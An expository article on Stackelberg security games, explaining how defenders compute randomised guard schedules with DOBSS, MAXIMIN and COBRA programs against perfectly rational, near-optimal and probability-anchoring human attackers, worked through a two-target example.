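# Security games against attackers who do not choose perfectly: models of the attacker's choice and the mixed-integer programs that plan against them

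## The defender's problem and the perfectly rational attacker

A Stackelberg security game is a game-theoretic model of guarding several places with too few guards. A defender first commits to a randomised allocation of guards over targets. An attacker, who can study that allocation, then chooses one target. The model is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, an economist who showed that in a market with two producers, a firm that can commit to its output gains an advantage. According to Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, Los Angeles International Airport has used a system based on this model to schedule security personnel since August 2007, and the US Federal Air Marshals Service has used one since October 2009.

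Both systems modelled the attacker as perfectly rational, meaning that he knows the chance of meeting a guard at every target and attacks the one with the highest expected payoff. Real people often settle for a target that is nearly the best, misjudge probabilities, weigh losses more heavily than gains, or make mistakes that become rarer as the stakes rise. Researchers have built a separate model of the attacker around each of these habits. Each model starts from the game with the perfectly rational attacker and changes some part of that game and of the optimisation program that solves it.

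### Targets, guards and coverage

If a defender posts her guards in the same places every day, an attacker can watch and then strike somewhere unguarded. *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) gives this as the reason to randomise where police officers, dog units or checkpoints are placed. Under a randomised schedule, the attacker considers each target's coverage, the probability that a guard protects it, written x with the target's index. If one guard must stand at either A or B, the coverage is x on A and 1 − x on B, so the single number x describes the whole schedule. With more guards, the defender randomises over whole assignments. Three guards can be assigned to eight targets in 56 ways, and a target's coverage is the total probability of the assignments that include it.

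Four payoffs describe each target. The attacker receives a reward if he finds it unguarded and a penalty if he meets a guard; the defender receives a reward for stopping him and a penalty for failing. The formal definition in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) requires only that guarding a target make an attack on it better for the defender and worse for the attacker. One side's gain need not equal the other's loss. For instance, a target may have great propaganda value to an attacker but matter little to its defenders.

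The expected payoffs from an attack on target t are then

```
attacker:  Uᵃ(t) = xₜ · (his penalty at t)  + (1 − xₜ) · (his reward at t)
defender:  Uᵈ(t) = xₜ · (her reward at t)   + (1 − xₜ) · (her penalty at t)
```

Both are straight lines in the coverage xₜ, a fact on which every linear program below depends. A game with two targets and one guard is enough to show how the pieces fit:

| Target | Attacker, if unguarded | Attacker, if guarded | Defender, if unguarded | Defender, if guarded |
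|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −4 | −8 | 2 |
| B | 4 | −6 | −1 | 3 |

With coverage x on A and 1 − x on B, the formulas become

```
attack on A:  attacker 6 − 10x,   defender 10x − 8
attack on B:  attacker 10x − 6,   defender 3 − 4x
```

An unopposed attack would be disastrous for the defender at A but only a nuisance at B, so she would much rather the attacker chose B. She can influence his choice only through her schedule.

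### What commitment is worth

Splitting the guard's time evenly is a poor plan. At x = 0.5 the attacker expects 1 from A and −1 from B, so he attacks A and the defender expects −3. She does better by keeping the guard at A permanently, because he then attacks B unopposed and she loses only 1. The attacker is indifferent between the targets when 6 − 10x = 10x − 6, that is, at x = 0.6. Below that point he attacks A, and her expected payoff is less than −2. Above it he attacks B, so moving more coverage to A lowers her payoff. Her best schedule is therefore x = 0.6, which gives her an expected payoff of 3 − 4(0.6) = 0.6 if he breaks the tie by attacking B.

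A defender can gain by letting her opponent study her plans. Suppose first that both sides choose at once and settle on a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone. In the two-target game, the defender again plays x = 0.6, the attacker chooses A with probability 2/7, and the defender expects −1/7, or about −0.14. If she instead commits to the same schedule in advance and the attacker, who is indifferent, chooses B, she gets 0.6. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved the general result that a leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as those from the Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game. The same holds against correlated equilibria, in which the players act on signals from a shared random device.

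Part of the leader's advantage comes from being able to commit to an action she would not want to take once the follower has chosen. Pita and colleagues illustrate this with a table of payoffs in which one of the leader's two actions is worse for her than the other, whatever the follower does. When both players move simultaneously, she never uses that action and earns 2. If she commits to it, the follower changes his choice in response and she earns 3. If she commits to playing each action with probability one half, she earns 3.5.

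### The tie at the best schedule

The solution x = 0.6 depends on how the attacker breaks a tie. At x = 0.6 both targets are worth 0 to him, so he has no reason to prefer B, and if he attacks A the defender gets −2. Game theorists have two conventions for such ties. The strong convention assumes that the attacker chooses the tied target that is best for the defender, and the weak convention assumes that he chooses the one that is worst for her. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE), the attacker responds optimally to every possible schedule and breaks ties in the defender's favour, and the defender picks the best schedule given those responses. In the two-target game the SSE is x = 0.6 with an attack on B.

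The strong convention is standard, even though it is odd to assume that an enemy will break ties in the defender's favour. The reason is partly technical. Under the weak convention, the defender earns −2 at x = 0.6, 0.56 at x = 0.61 and 0.596 at x = 0.601. The payoff approaches 0.6 as x falls towards 0.6 but never reaches it, so no schedule is optimal and the game has no weak equilibrium. Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala adopt the favourable tie-break in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* to ensure that an optimal strategy exists.

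Assuming that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour is also reasonable in practice, because she can practically force that choice. In the same example, if she guards A very slightly more than 0.6 of the time, B becomes strictly better for the attacker and she gives up almost nothing. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) generalises this argument. It shows that in generic games, meaning all but exceptional payoff tables, the leader's equilibrium payoff is a single number, so optimistic and pessimistic tie-breaking lead to the same value.

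Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, found that the security literature had relied on this argument in places where it fails. The small adjustment requires taking a little coverage away from one target without affecting the others, which many defenders cannot do. An air marshal who boards a row of connecting flights protects all of them or none. In one of the paper's examples, a single guard can protect either targets 1, 2 and 3 together or target 4 alone. The attacker gains 1, 2 or 3 from an unguarded attack on targets 1, 2 or 3 respectively, and loses the same amount if caught. If the guard covers the group with probability c, his expected payoffs are therefore 1 − 2c, 2(1 − 2c) and 3(1 − 2c). Target 2 is never strictly his best choice, because he gains more at target 3 when c is below ½ and loses less at target 1 when c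 is above ½. At c = ½ all three targets give him zero. The defender earns 100 for catching him at target 2 and loses nothing if he succeeds there, so in the SSE c is ½, he attacks target 2, and her expected payoff is 50. But any small change in c makes him attack target 1 or target 3 instead, where her expected payoff is close to zero. The best outcome she can bring about is an attack on target 4, at c = 9/14, which gives her about 8.8.

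It is harder to say how often this happens. Guo and colleagues generated random games in ten settings with 400 to 800 targets and three to five guards. In 18 to 38 per cent of the games, the defender's SSE payoff was higher than the SSE schedule could guarantee, and in 4 to 14 per cent of the games another schedule would have guaranteed more. The payoffs were whole numbers with magnitudes from 0 to 5, which probably makes exact ties more common than finely graded payoffs would. They also proved that the problem does not arise if guards may skip any target on their route and the attacked target already has some coverage. The two-target game meets that condition, since B has coverage 0.4.

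The tie still matters even where the small adjustment works. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, call an optimal commitment unstable if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. They proved that if the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn from any continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader's optimal commitment is unique and either involves no randomisation or is unstable. In the two-target game, the worse response gives the defender 2.6 less than the better one, which is large next to the 0.6 at stake. Zero-sum games don't have this problem, because a tie for the attacker is also a tie for the defender.

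The theorem does not automatically apply to every security game. It treats each entry of the payoff table as free to vary, but in a game with three or more targets many entries must be equal, because attacking an unguarded target yields the same payoff wherever else the guard is. But Guo and colleagues describe a separate reason that ties arise in security games. A good allocation avoids giving a target more coverage than it needs, which tends to leave several targets equally attractive.

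The defender's small adjustment therefore protects her less than it seems to. At x = 0.61, a perfect attacker attacks B and she earns 0.56. If he attacked A instead, his payoff would fall by only 0.2, while hers would fall by nearly 2.5.

### DOBSS: the best response as a set of constraints

With a single attacker whose payoffs she knows, the defender can find her SSE by solving one small problem per target. For each target, she maximises her payoff subject to the requirement that attacking it is the attacker's best response, and she then keeps the best result. Letchford and colleagues describe this method, which goes back to Conitzer and Sandholm in 2006. Each problem is a linear program, meaning that its objective and constraints are linear, and computers solve these quickly. In the two-target game, B is the best response only if x ≥ 0.6, which gives the defender at most 0.6, and A is the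 best response only if x ≤ 0.6, which gives her at most −2.

DOBSS, the Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver, puts all of this into one program. Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, introduced it for the harder case in which the defender does not know which of several attackers she faces, but the construction is easiest to follow with one. Let xᵢ be the probability of guard assignment i. With a single guard each assignment protects one target, so xᵢ is also that target's coverage. Let qⱼ equal 1 if the attacker chooses target j and 0 if he does not. Dᵢⱼ and Cᵢⱼ are the defender's and the attacker's payoffs when assignment i meets an attack on j, v is the attacker's best attainable expected payoff, and M is a very large constant. The defender solves

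```
maximise     Σᵢ Σⱼ Dᵢⱼ xᵢ qⱼ
subject to   Σᵢ xᵢ = 1,   xᵢ ≥ 0
             Σⱼ qⱼ = 1,   qⱼ ∈ {0, 1}
             0 ≤ v − Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ xᵢ ≤ (1 − qⱼ) M      for every target j
```

The last line alone makes the attacker rational. Its left half requires v to be at least his expected payoff at every target. Its right half is a big-M constraint, which the 0/1 variable qⱼ switches on or off. For a target he does not choose, qⱼ = 0 and the right-hand side is M, which is too large to restrict anything. For the target he chooses, qⱼ = 1 and the right-hand side is zero, so v can be no larger than his payoff there. Together, the two halves make v equal to his payoff at the chosen target and at least his payoff at every other target, so the chosen target is a best response.

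In the two-target game, the constraints are 0 ≤ v − (6 − 10x) ≤ (1 − q_A)M for A and 0 ≤ v − (10x − 6) ≤ (1 − q_B)M for B. Setting q_B = 1 fixes v at 10x − 6, and the left inequality for A then requires x ≥ 0.6, as before. M = 12 is large enough because the attacker's payoffs at the two targets never differ by more than 12. M = 5 would be too small, since it would exclude every schedule with x below 0.35 or above 0.85, even though the game allows them. At x = 0.6 the constraints allow either target, and the solver returns B because that gives the defender the higher payoff. Maximising the defender's payoff therefore implements the strong convention without a separate rule for ties.

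The objective still multiplies two unknowns, xᵢ and qⱼ, which makes this a mixed-integer quadratic program, and solvers handle those less well than linear ones. Paruchuri and colleagues replace the product with a single variable, zᵢⱼ = xᵢqⱼ, the probability that the defender uses assignment i while the attacker strikes j. Since exactly one qⱼ equals 1, a table of the z values has one column that contains the whole schedule and zeros everywhere else. Two linear conditions enforce this: all the z values add up to 1, and each column j adds up to at least qⱼ. Summing across row i recovers xᵢ. The objective is now linear in z, so the problem is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), in which some variables must be whole numbers and the objective and constraints are all linear.

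### Several types of attacker

A defender seldom knows exactly what her opponent wants. The Bayesian version of the game gives her a list of attacker types, each with its own payoffs and a probability pₗ that she will face type l. DOBSS gives each type its own choice variables and its own best-response constraint and weights the defender's payoffs by those probabilities:

```
maximise     Σₗ pₗ Σᵢ Σⱼ Dˡᵢⱼ zˡᵢⱼ
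subject to   Σᵢ Σⱼ zˡᵢⱼ = 1                                    for every type l
             qˡⱼ ≤ Σᵢ zˡᵢⱼ ≤ 1                                 for every l, j
             Σⱼ qˡⱼ = 1,   qˡⱼ ∈ {0, 1},   0 ≤ zˡᵢⱼ ≤ 1
             0 ≤ vˡ − Σᵢ Cˡᵢⱼ (Σₕ zˡᵢₕ) ≤ (1 − qˡⱼ) M          for every l, j
             Σⱼ zˡᵢⱼ = Σⱼ z¹ᵢⱼ                                 for every l, i
```

The last line ties the types together. The defender cannot tell them apart beforehand, so all of them must face the same schedule.

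Suppose the two-target game has a second type of attacker, who would gain 8 at A instead of 6. He switches from A to B at x = 7/11, about 0.636, rather than at 0.6. The defender can stay at 0.6 and accept −2 whenever the second type appears, or move to 0.636, where both types attack B and she gets 0.45 whichever type appears. Moving is better if the second type has more than about a 5.6 per cent chance of appearing. DOBSS resolves this kind of trade-off across many types and assignments at once.

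The older approach, known as the Harsanyi transformation, combines the types into a single composite attacker, each of whose actions lists what every type would do. With eight targets and five types, the composite attacker has 8⁵ = 32,768 actions. DOBSS needs one 0/1 variable per target per type, 40 in all, and Paruchuri and colleagues proved that it reaches the same optimum. They timed the methods on simulated games in which robbers choose among houses on a patrol route. With two houses and 14 types of robber, solving one linear program per composite action took about 1,000 seconds, while DOBSS took less than a tenth of a second. With four houses, the older method could solve games with only up to five types within the half-hour limit, while DOBSS solved the game with all 14 in under 400 seconds.

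Finding the best commitment against several attacker types is still NP-hard, so no method can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. In the worst case, DOBSS may have to search all 32,768 combinations, although in practice the solver discards most of them early. Letchford and colleagues found that settling for an approximate solution helps little. Separately, Korzhyk and colleagues point out that programs of this kind are practical only for small security games, because they list every guard assignment explicitly and the number of assignments grows rapidly as guards and targets are added.

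### MAXIMIN: planning without a model of the attacker

DOBSS relies entirely on the attacker's payoffs and on his acting upon them. MAXIMIN ignores both. It maximises γ, the least that the defender can expect whichever target the attacker chooses:

```
maximise     γ
subject to   Σᵢ Dᵢⱼ xᵢ ≥ γ      for every target j
             Σᵢ xᵢ = 1,   xᵢ ≥ 0
```

The program has no 0/1 variables and no M, because there is no best response to represent. It is a linear program and can be solved in polynomial time. If the defender's payoffs depend on the attacker's type, each type gets its own γ, and the objective weights each γ by the corresponding pₗ.

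For the two-target game the constraints are 10x − 8 ≥ γ and 3 − 4x ≥ γ. The left side of the first rises with x and that of the second falls, so the worst case is best where they are equal, at x = 11/14 ≈ 0.786, which gives γ = −1/7, about −0.14. The defender then gets the same payoff whether the attacker chooses A or B. Compared with the SSE, she gives up about 0.74 if the attacker chooses perfectly, but avoids the −2 she would get if he attacked A. MAXIMIN gives her the higher expected payoff if she thinks there is more than a 2 in 7 chance that an attacker facing the SSE schedule would choose A.

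Her caution wastes coverage, though. At x = 0.786 the attacker expects −1.86 from A and +1.86 from B. He would give up 3.7 points by attacking A, yet MAXIMIN still allocates coverage as if that choice were as likely as any other. Pita and colleagues use MAXIMIN as a baseline for this kind of reason, since a model of the attacker has to beat a schedule that uses no model.

### What he picks, what he has seen, what he wants

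Suppose the defender plays x = 0.61 as a precaution, and the attacker still attacks A. The defender's expected payoff is then −1.9. Pita and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uncertainty about an attacker, and each could explain this choice.

The attacker may have chosen imprecisely. He knows that x is 0.61 and has the payoffs shown in the table, but A is only 0.2 worse than B, and he did not work out the difference or did not care about it. Or he may have seen too little of the schedule. If he watched for twenty days and found the guard at A on eleven of them, he would estimate x at 0.55, expect 0.5 from A and −0.5 from B, and correctly choose A given that estimate. Or the defender may have been wrong about what the attacker wants. An attacker who would gain 8 at A expects 0.68 there and only 0.1 at B, so A is his better target.

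DOBSS handles only uncertainty about what the attacker wants. Each of its attacker types observes the schedule perfectly and maximises its payoff without error. Adding types with slightly distorted payoffs to represent an attacker who makes mistakes would require a probability for each type, and Pita and colleagues neither have nor assume probabilities for the ways in which a person might err. Each extra type would also enlarge a problem that is already NP-hard. Their COBRA programs instead protect the defender against any choice within a fixed margin of the attacker's best. The three kinds of uncertainty overlap somewhat, since, as Korzhyk and colleagues note, planning for an imperfect attacker also gives some protection against errors in estimating his payoffs.

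Korzhyk and colleagues proved that if guards are free to skip targets on their routes, every SSE schedule is also the defender's half of some Nash equilibrium. A defender who cannot tell whether the attacker is watching can therefore use the same schedule either way. This was true of x = 0.6 in the two-target game above, although her expected payoff drops from 0.6 to −0.14 if he moves without looking. The result covers an attacker who sees everything and one who sees nothing and reasons his way to equilibrium, but not one who trusts a few observations, such as the attacker with twenty days of notes.

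## Attackers who settle for a nearly best target

At x = 0.61 in the two-target game, an attacker who picks A instead of B gives up 0.2, and the defender ends up nearly 2.5 worse off. Pita and colleagues protect her by assuming less about his choice. They suppose that he may attack any target whose expected payoff lies within a margin ε of the best he could get, and they call such a choice ε-optimal. The defender plans for whichever of these targets would hurt her most:

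```
near-best targets:   N(x) = all targets t with Uᵃ(t) > (his best Uᵃ) − ε
defender's problem:  choose x to maximise the smallest Uᵈ(t) over t in N(x)
```

The defender plans for the worst case because she has no probabilities for the attacker's possible choices. This doesn't require the attacker to know or care what she would lose. With ε = 2, both targets are near-best at x = 0.61, so that schedule's worst-case payoff to her is only −1.9.

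Game theorists had already studied near-optimal play as ε-equilibrium, a pair of strategies in a simultaneous game from which neither player could gain more than ε by switching. Pita and colleagues allow only the attacker to play near-optimally, and the defender still optimises exactly.

Trembling-hand perfection, another older idea, assumes that a player occasionally takes an unintended action, and asks which strategies survive as the chance of a mistake shrinks towards zero. A tremble can lead to any action, whereas an ε-optimal attacker always stays within his margin. The two assumptions can also lead to different schedules. If the attacker in the two-target game means to attack B but hits A by accident with probability p, then for x above 0.6 the defender expects (1 − p)(3 − 4x) + p(10x − 8), which falls as x rises if p is below 2/7. Small trembles therefore give her no reason to move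 away from the tie at 0.6, but a margin does. *Quasi-Perfect Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2018) is part of a line of work that adds trembles to Stackelberg games with several moves, where the leader's plan should also make sense at points that the game is not expected to reach.

### The COBRA(0, ε) program

Pita and colleagues call their family of programs COBRA, for Combined Observability and Rationality Assumption. The zero in COBRA(0, ε) switches off the part that deals with attackers who misjudge how the guards are spread. With one attacker type, the defender solves

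```
maximise     γ
subject to   Σᵢ xᵢ = 1,   xᵢ ≥ 0
             Σⱼ hⱼ = 1,   Σⱼ qⱼ ≥ 1,   hⱼ ≤ qⱼ,   hⱼ, qⱼ ∈ {0, 1}
             0 ≤ v − Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ xᵢ ≤ (1 − hⱼ) M                    for every target j
             ε (1 − qⱼ) ≤ v − Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ xᵢ ≤ ε + (1 − qⱼ) M       for every target j
             γ ≤ Σᵢ Dᵢⱼ xᵢ + (1 − qⱼ) M                        for every target j
```

In DOBSS, a single variable per target both identifies the attacker's best response and determines which of the defender's payoffs counts. COBRA needs separate variables for these two purposes, because the defender's payoffs at several targets can now count at once. The variable hⱼ marks one true best response. The DOBSS best-response constraint, with h in place of q, sets v to the highest payoff the attacker can get.

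The variable qⱼ marks the near-best targets. The quantity v − Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ xᵢ is the attacker's sacrifice at target j, the amount he gives up by attacking there instead of at his best target. If qⱼ = 0, the left half of the constraint requires a sacrifice of at least ε, so every target with a smaller sacrifice must be marked. If qⱼ = 1, the right half requires a sacrifice of at most ε, so no target with a larger sacrifice can be marked. The condition hⱼ ≤ qⱼ ensures that the attacker's best target is also marked.

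The last constraint caps the objective γ at the defender's expected payoff at each marked target. The large M makes the constraint irrelevant at unmarked targets. Since the defender maximises γ, it equals her lowest expected payoff among the marked targets.

In the two-target game with ε = 2, at x = 0.65 the attacker expects −0.5 from A and 0.5 from B, so his sacrifice at A is 1. The program can leave A unmarked only if that sacrifice is at least 2, so it must mark A, and γ can be at most 10(0.65) − 8 = −1.5. At x = 0.7 he expects −1 from A and 1 from B, so his sacrifice is 2. The program can then leave A unmarked, and γ rises to 3 − 4(0.7) = 0.2.

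With several attacker types, each type gets its own v, γ, h and q, and the objective weights each γ by the probability of that type. The program then has two 0/1 variables per target per type, twice as many as DOBSS, so eight targets and five types require 80 instead of 40. But its objective never multiplies x by q, so it does not need the table of z variables that DOBSS uses. Pita and colleagues expected COBRA(0, ε) to be somewhat slower than DOBSS but measured about the same running times.

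### Four properties of the program

At ε = 0 the program gives the same schedule as DOBSS. The constraint on q becomes 0 ≤ v − Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ xᵢ ≤ (1 − qⱼ)M, which is identical to the constraint on h, so only true best responses can be marked. If two targets tie, the program may mark one or both. Marking a second target can only lower γ, so the solver marks the one that is better for the defender, as in the strong Stackelberg convention.

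Raising ε never raises the defender's value. For any fixed schedule, a wider margin keeps every target that was already near-best and may add others, so the defender's minimum payoff over these targets cannot rise. Since this is true of every schedule, the value of the best schedule cannot rise either.

The program becomes MAXIMIN when ε is larger than 2K, where K is the largest absolute value among the attacker's payoffs. His expected payoffs all lie between −K and K, so no sacrifice can exceed 2K, and the program must mark every target under every schedule.

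In a zero-sum game, ε makes no difference, so COBRA(0, ε) does no better for the defender than planning against an attacker who chooses perfectly. Her payoff is the attacker's with the sign reversed, so his best target is always her worst. Whatever the margin, her value under a given schedule is therefore her payoff at his best target. She maximises it with the minimax schedule, which holds the attacker's best expected payoff as low as possible. If her payoffs in the two-target game were 10x − 6 at A and 6 − 10x at B, the exact opposites of the attacker's, she would play x = 0.6 for every ε.

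### Solving the two-target game with a margin

To put A outside the margin, the defender must make the attacker's sacrifice there at least ε. The sacrifice is (10x − 6) − (6 − 10x) = 20x − 12, so she needs x ≥ 0.6 + ε/20. Extra coverage on A lowers her payoff at B, so she chooses the smallest such x and gets 3 − 4x = 0.6 − 0.2ε.

| Margin ε | Coverage on A | Defender's value γ | Her payoff if he attacks A |
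|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SSE) | 0.60 | 0.60 | −2.00 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.40 | −1.50 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| 3.71 or more (MAXIMIN) | 0.786 | −0.14 | −0.14 |

The solution reaches MAXIMIN at ε = 26/7, about 3.71. Beyond that, keeping A outside the margin would need so much coverage that the defender's payoff at B would fall below −0.14, so she does better to accept that the attacker may choose either target. The general bound, 2K = 12, is much higher because it guarantees that both targets are near-best even under schedules she would never use, such as x = 0, where A is worth 12 more to the attacker than B.

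The same margin that protects against careless choice also protects against an attacker who misreads the schedule or whose payoffs differ from those assumed. At x = 0.7, an attacker who misreads the schedule picks A only if he believes its coverage is below 0.6. His estimate must therefore be off by more than 0.1. An attacker who would gain 8 at A, instead of the assumed 6, expects −0.4 there and 1 at B, so he still attacks B.

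How much this matters depends on how well the attacker knows the schedule. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) analyses followers who see only a finite number of the leader's moves. When the optimal commitment is randomised and the leader's payoff jumps at the tie, she falls short of her ideal payoff for any finite number of observations. In the two-target game, suppose the attacker watches for twenty days, takes the observed frequency as the true coverage, and attacks A if he saw the guard there on fewer than twelve days. Under x = 0.6, he attacks A about 40 per cent of the time, and the defender expects −0.45. Under x = 0.7, he attacks A about 11 per cent of the time, and she expects 0.06. MAXIMIN would give her −0.14. The margin of 2 therefore does better against this attacker than either no margin or MAXIMIN, though against a perfect attacker it gives her 0.4 less than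 no margin.

### Why randomised commitments tend to be fragile

Optimal commitments that need randomisation usually have the weakness seen in the tie at x = 0.6, and *Pure or Unstable*, the 2026 paper by Bulinski and colleagues, shows why. The leader's possible schedules can be divided into regions according to which response the follower likes best. Within a region the leader's payoff is linear, so it is highest at a corner. If the unique optimal commitment is randomised, it must be at a corner where two regions meet, such as x = 0.6 in the two-target game, and there the follower is indifferent between two responses. The leader's payoffs from those two responses would be equal only by coincidence, which has probability zero when payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution.

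If the follower's payoffs are also drawn at random, an optimal commitment without randomisation is stable with probability one, so only randomised optimal commitments are unstable. Bulinski and colleagues also bound how often the harm is trivial. When the leader's payoffs are uniform between −W and W, the probability that her commitment is randomised and the worse response lowers her payoff by no more than g is at most a constant times g/W, where the constant depends on how many actions each player has. They note that the bound does not show that the harm is usually large.

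Bulinski and colleagues warn that a leader who moves only slightly away from the tie is still exposed to a follower who accepts a small loss. They suggest methods such as COBRA, or the version of the same idea that *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) analyses for Stackelberg games in general.

### What a margin costs in general

Gan and colleagues count a target as near-best only if it is strictly less than ε below the best, and they prove that an optimal schedule then always exists. If a target exactly ε below the best also counted, an optimal schedule might not exist. With ε = 2, A would count at x = 0.7 and the defender would get −1, but at x = 0.701 it would not count and she would get 0.196. Her value would approach 0.2 as x fell toward 0.7 but never reach it, so no schedule would be optimal.

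They criticise COBRA for allowing equality on both sides of its constraint, so that the attacker in effect breaks ties against the defender when his sacrifice is below ε but in her favour when it equals ε. The objection is valid against the verbal definition, "within ε", but does not change the program's answer. When a sacrifice equals ε exactly, the solver can choose whether to mark the target, and it leaves the target unmarked if marking it would lower γ. COBRA(0, ε) therefore finds the same value as the strict definition for any positive ε.

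Their main theorem puts the defender's robust value between her MAXIMIN value and her SSE value, and limits how fast it can fall as the margin ε grows. The limit depends on the inducibility gap, Δ. For each response the attacker could make, there is a largest amount by which the defender can make it better for him than every other response, and Δ is the smallest of these amounts. In the two-target game, she can make A better than B by 12 if she leaves A unguarded, and B better than A by 8 if she always guards A, so Δ = 8. If ε is smaller than Δ, her robust value falls short of her SSE value by at most ε/Δ times the range of her payoffs.

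The proof builds a schedule that achieves this. It starts from the SSE, where the attacker's chosen target is at least tied for best, and mixes in, with weight ε/Δ, a schedule that makes this target better than every other by Δ. In the mixture the target leads by at least ε, so it is the only near-best target. For ε = 2 the weight is one quarter, and the mixture is 0.75(0.6) + 0.25(1) = 0.7, which here is also the COBRA schedule. The general bound on the defender's loss is a quarter of the range of her payoffs, or 2.75, but she loses only 0.4.

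Security games do not always meet the theorem's condition. In the opening example by Guo and colleagues, a single guard has four targets to protect but only four permitted assignments. The attacker chooses target 2 in the SSE, but no way of randomising over those assignments makes it strictly his best choice, so Δ cannot be positive. The defender's value there is −1/3 when ε is zero and at most −1/2 when ε is above zero. When computing an SSE, the defender can also delete a minor target that the attacker would never rank first, but she must keep it in the game when she plans with a margin, because he may still settle for it.

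The value the leader loses with each extra unit of the margin ε can vary. Gan and colleagues prove that when the leader has only two actions and ε is below Δ, this loss stays level or falls as ε grows. With three or more actions, it can rise and fall, and beyond Δ the leader's value can drop suddenly.

Gan and colleagues construct a game in which the SSE and MAXIMIN schedules both fall short of the best robust value against a near-optimal attacker by at least a quarter of the payoff scale. In the two-target game with ε = 2, if the attacker picks the near-best target that is worst for the defender, the defender gets −2 under the SSE schedule, −0.14 under MAXIMIN and 0.2 at x = 0.7.

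Finding the best schedule is harder than finding an SSE. With one attacker type, the defender can find an SSE by solving one linear program per target. With a margin, she must also decide which combination of targets to leave near-best, and n targets have up to 2ⁿ combinations. Gan and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even with one type and even if the defender accepts a small error that shrinks as the number of responses grows. Their proof relies on payoff tables in which the same action by the leader can benefit both sides at a given response. Security games don't have such payoffs, so they may be easier to solve. When Δ is much larger than ε, the mixture described above is a good approximation and takes almost no computation.

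*Robust Bilevel Optimization for Near-Optimal Lower-Level Solutions* (2019) applies a similar margin outside game theory, to problems in which one decision-maker must allow for another's optimisation. The margin ensures that the first decision-maker's constraints still hold when the second's response is only near-optimal.

### The hard cutoff

COBRA plans for an attack on any target inside the margin and gives no weight to attacks on targets outside it. Pita, John and colleagues, who include some of COBRA's inventors, object in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2012) that an attacker who strays beyond ε can still do the defender unlimited harm. Suppose the defender would lose 80 instead of 8 from an unopposed attack on A. With ε = 2, A would still lie outside the margin, so COBRA would still choose x = 0.7 and report a value of 0.2, even though an attack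 on A would now leave her with −22.6.

This is likely to happen in practice because the defender has no reason to cover a dangerous target beyond the point where it reaches the edge of the margin, since more coverage there would leave less for other targets. At x = 0.7 the attacker's sacrifice at A is exactly 2, so the schedule fails if he will give up even slightly more than she assumed. COBRA has moved the point of failure from a sacrifice of zero to a sacrifice of ε, and has reduced the harm there from 2.6 to 1.2. MATCH, the alternative that Pita, John and colleagues propose, has no cutoff and instead limits the defender's loss in proportion to the attacker's sacrifice.

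So the choice of ε matters a great deal, and Pita and colleagues had no principled way to make it. For their experiments with eight targets, they wanted a single positive value for all their games that would produce schedules clearly different from those of DOBSS and MAXIMIN. They chose 2.5, which left three or four targets nearly best. The right value also depends on the scale of the payoffs. If every attacker payoff in the two-target game were doubled, a perfect attacker would behave as before, but ε = 2 would raise the coverage on A to only 0.65 instead of 0.7.

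Gan and colleagues offer guidance on setting the margin to allow for the defender's errors about what the attacker wants. If her estimate of each attacker payoff is off by at most 0.5, her estimate of the difference between two targets is off by at most 1, so adding 1 to the margin preserves her guarantee. This adjustment does not account for how much the attacker will give up through carelessness, which she can learn only from how people actually choose.

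## Attackers who misjudge how the guards are spread

A margin ε protects the defender whichever way the attacker errs, but she can do better if she knows which way he tends to err. Psychologists have found that people who know nothing about a set of possible events usually treat them as equally likely, and move away from that assumption slowly as they learn more. Pita and colleagues call this anchoring and take it from support theory, a psychological account of how people judge probabilities. An attacker with this bias believes that the guards are spread more evenly than they are. In the two-target game, he underestimates the coverage of A whenever it is above one half.

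### Equal chances of what?

*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) suggests that a typical person starts from equal probabilities for all the events under consideration and adjusts them too little. The starting point therefore depends on which events the person has in mind. *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Fox and Rottenstreich, 2003) gives the example of next week's weather. People tend to think of two possibilities and start from 1/2 when asked whether Sunday will be hotter than any other day, but they tend to think of seven and start from 1/7 when asked how likely it is that the hottest day will be Sunday.

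In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated four of these experiments with 603 American participants. The bias appeared in most of the tasks where people stated a probability, though more weakly than in the original experiments. They found no consistent support for it in the experiment where people chose between two options, which is closer to what an attacker does. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (2025) cites other experiments that found the bias in choices with real incentives, so the evidence on choices is mixed.

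In COBRA, the anchored attacker starts from equal probabilities for all guard assignments. With three guards and eight targets, this gives every target a coverage of 3/8. An attacker who asks only whether a particular target has a guard might start from 1/2 instead. The difference is larger when guards patrol routes. Suppose one guard covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 2 and 3. If the attacker starts from equal probabilities for the two routes, he takes target 2 to be certainly covered, but an attacker who knew only that one guard was protecting three targets would hardly assume this. In the two-target game, all these starting points are 1/2.

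### Two formulas for the anchored belief

Let N be the number of guard assignments, xᵢ the real probability of assignment i, and x′ᵢ the probability that the attacker believes. The anchoring weight α is the share of his belief that stays on equal chances. Pita and colleagues consider two formulas:

```
odds form:     x′ᵢ / (1 − x′ᵢ) = (1 / (N − 1))^α · (xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ))^(1 − α)
linear form:   x′ᵢ = α / N + (1 − α) xᵢ
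```

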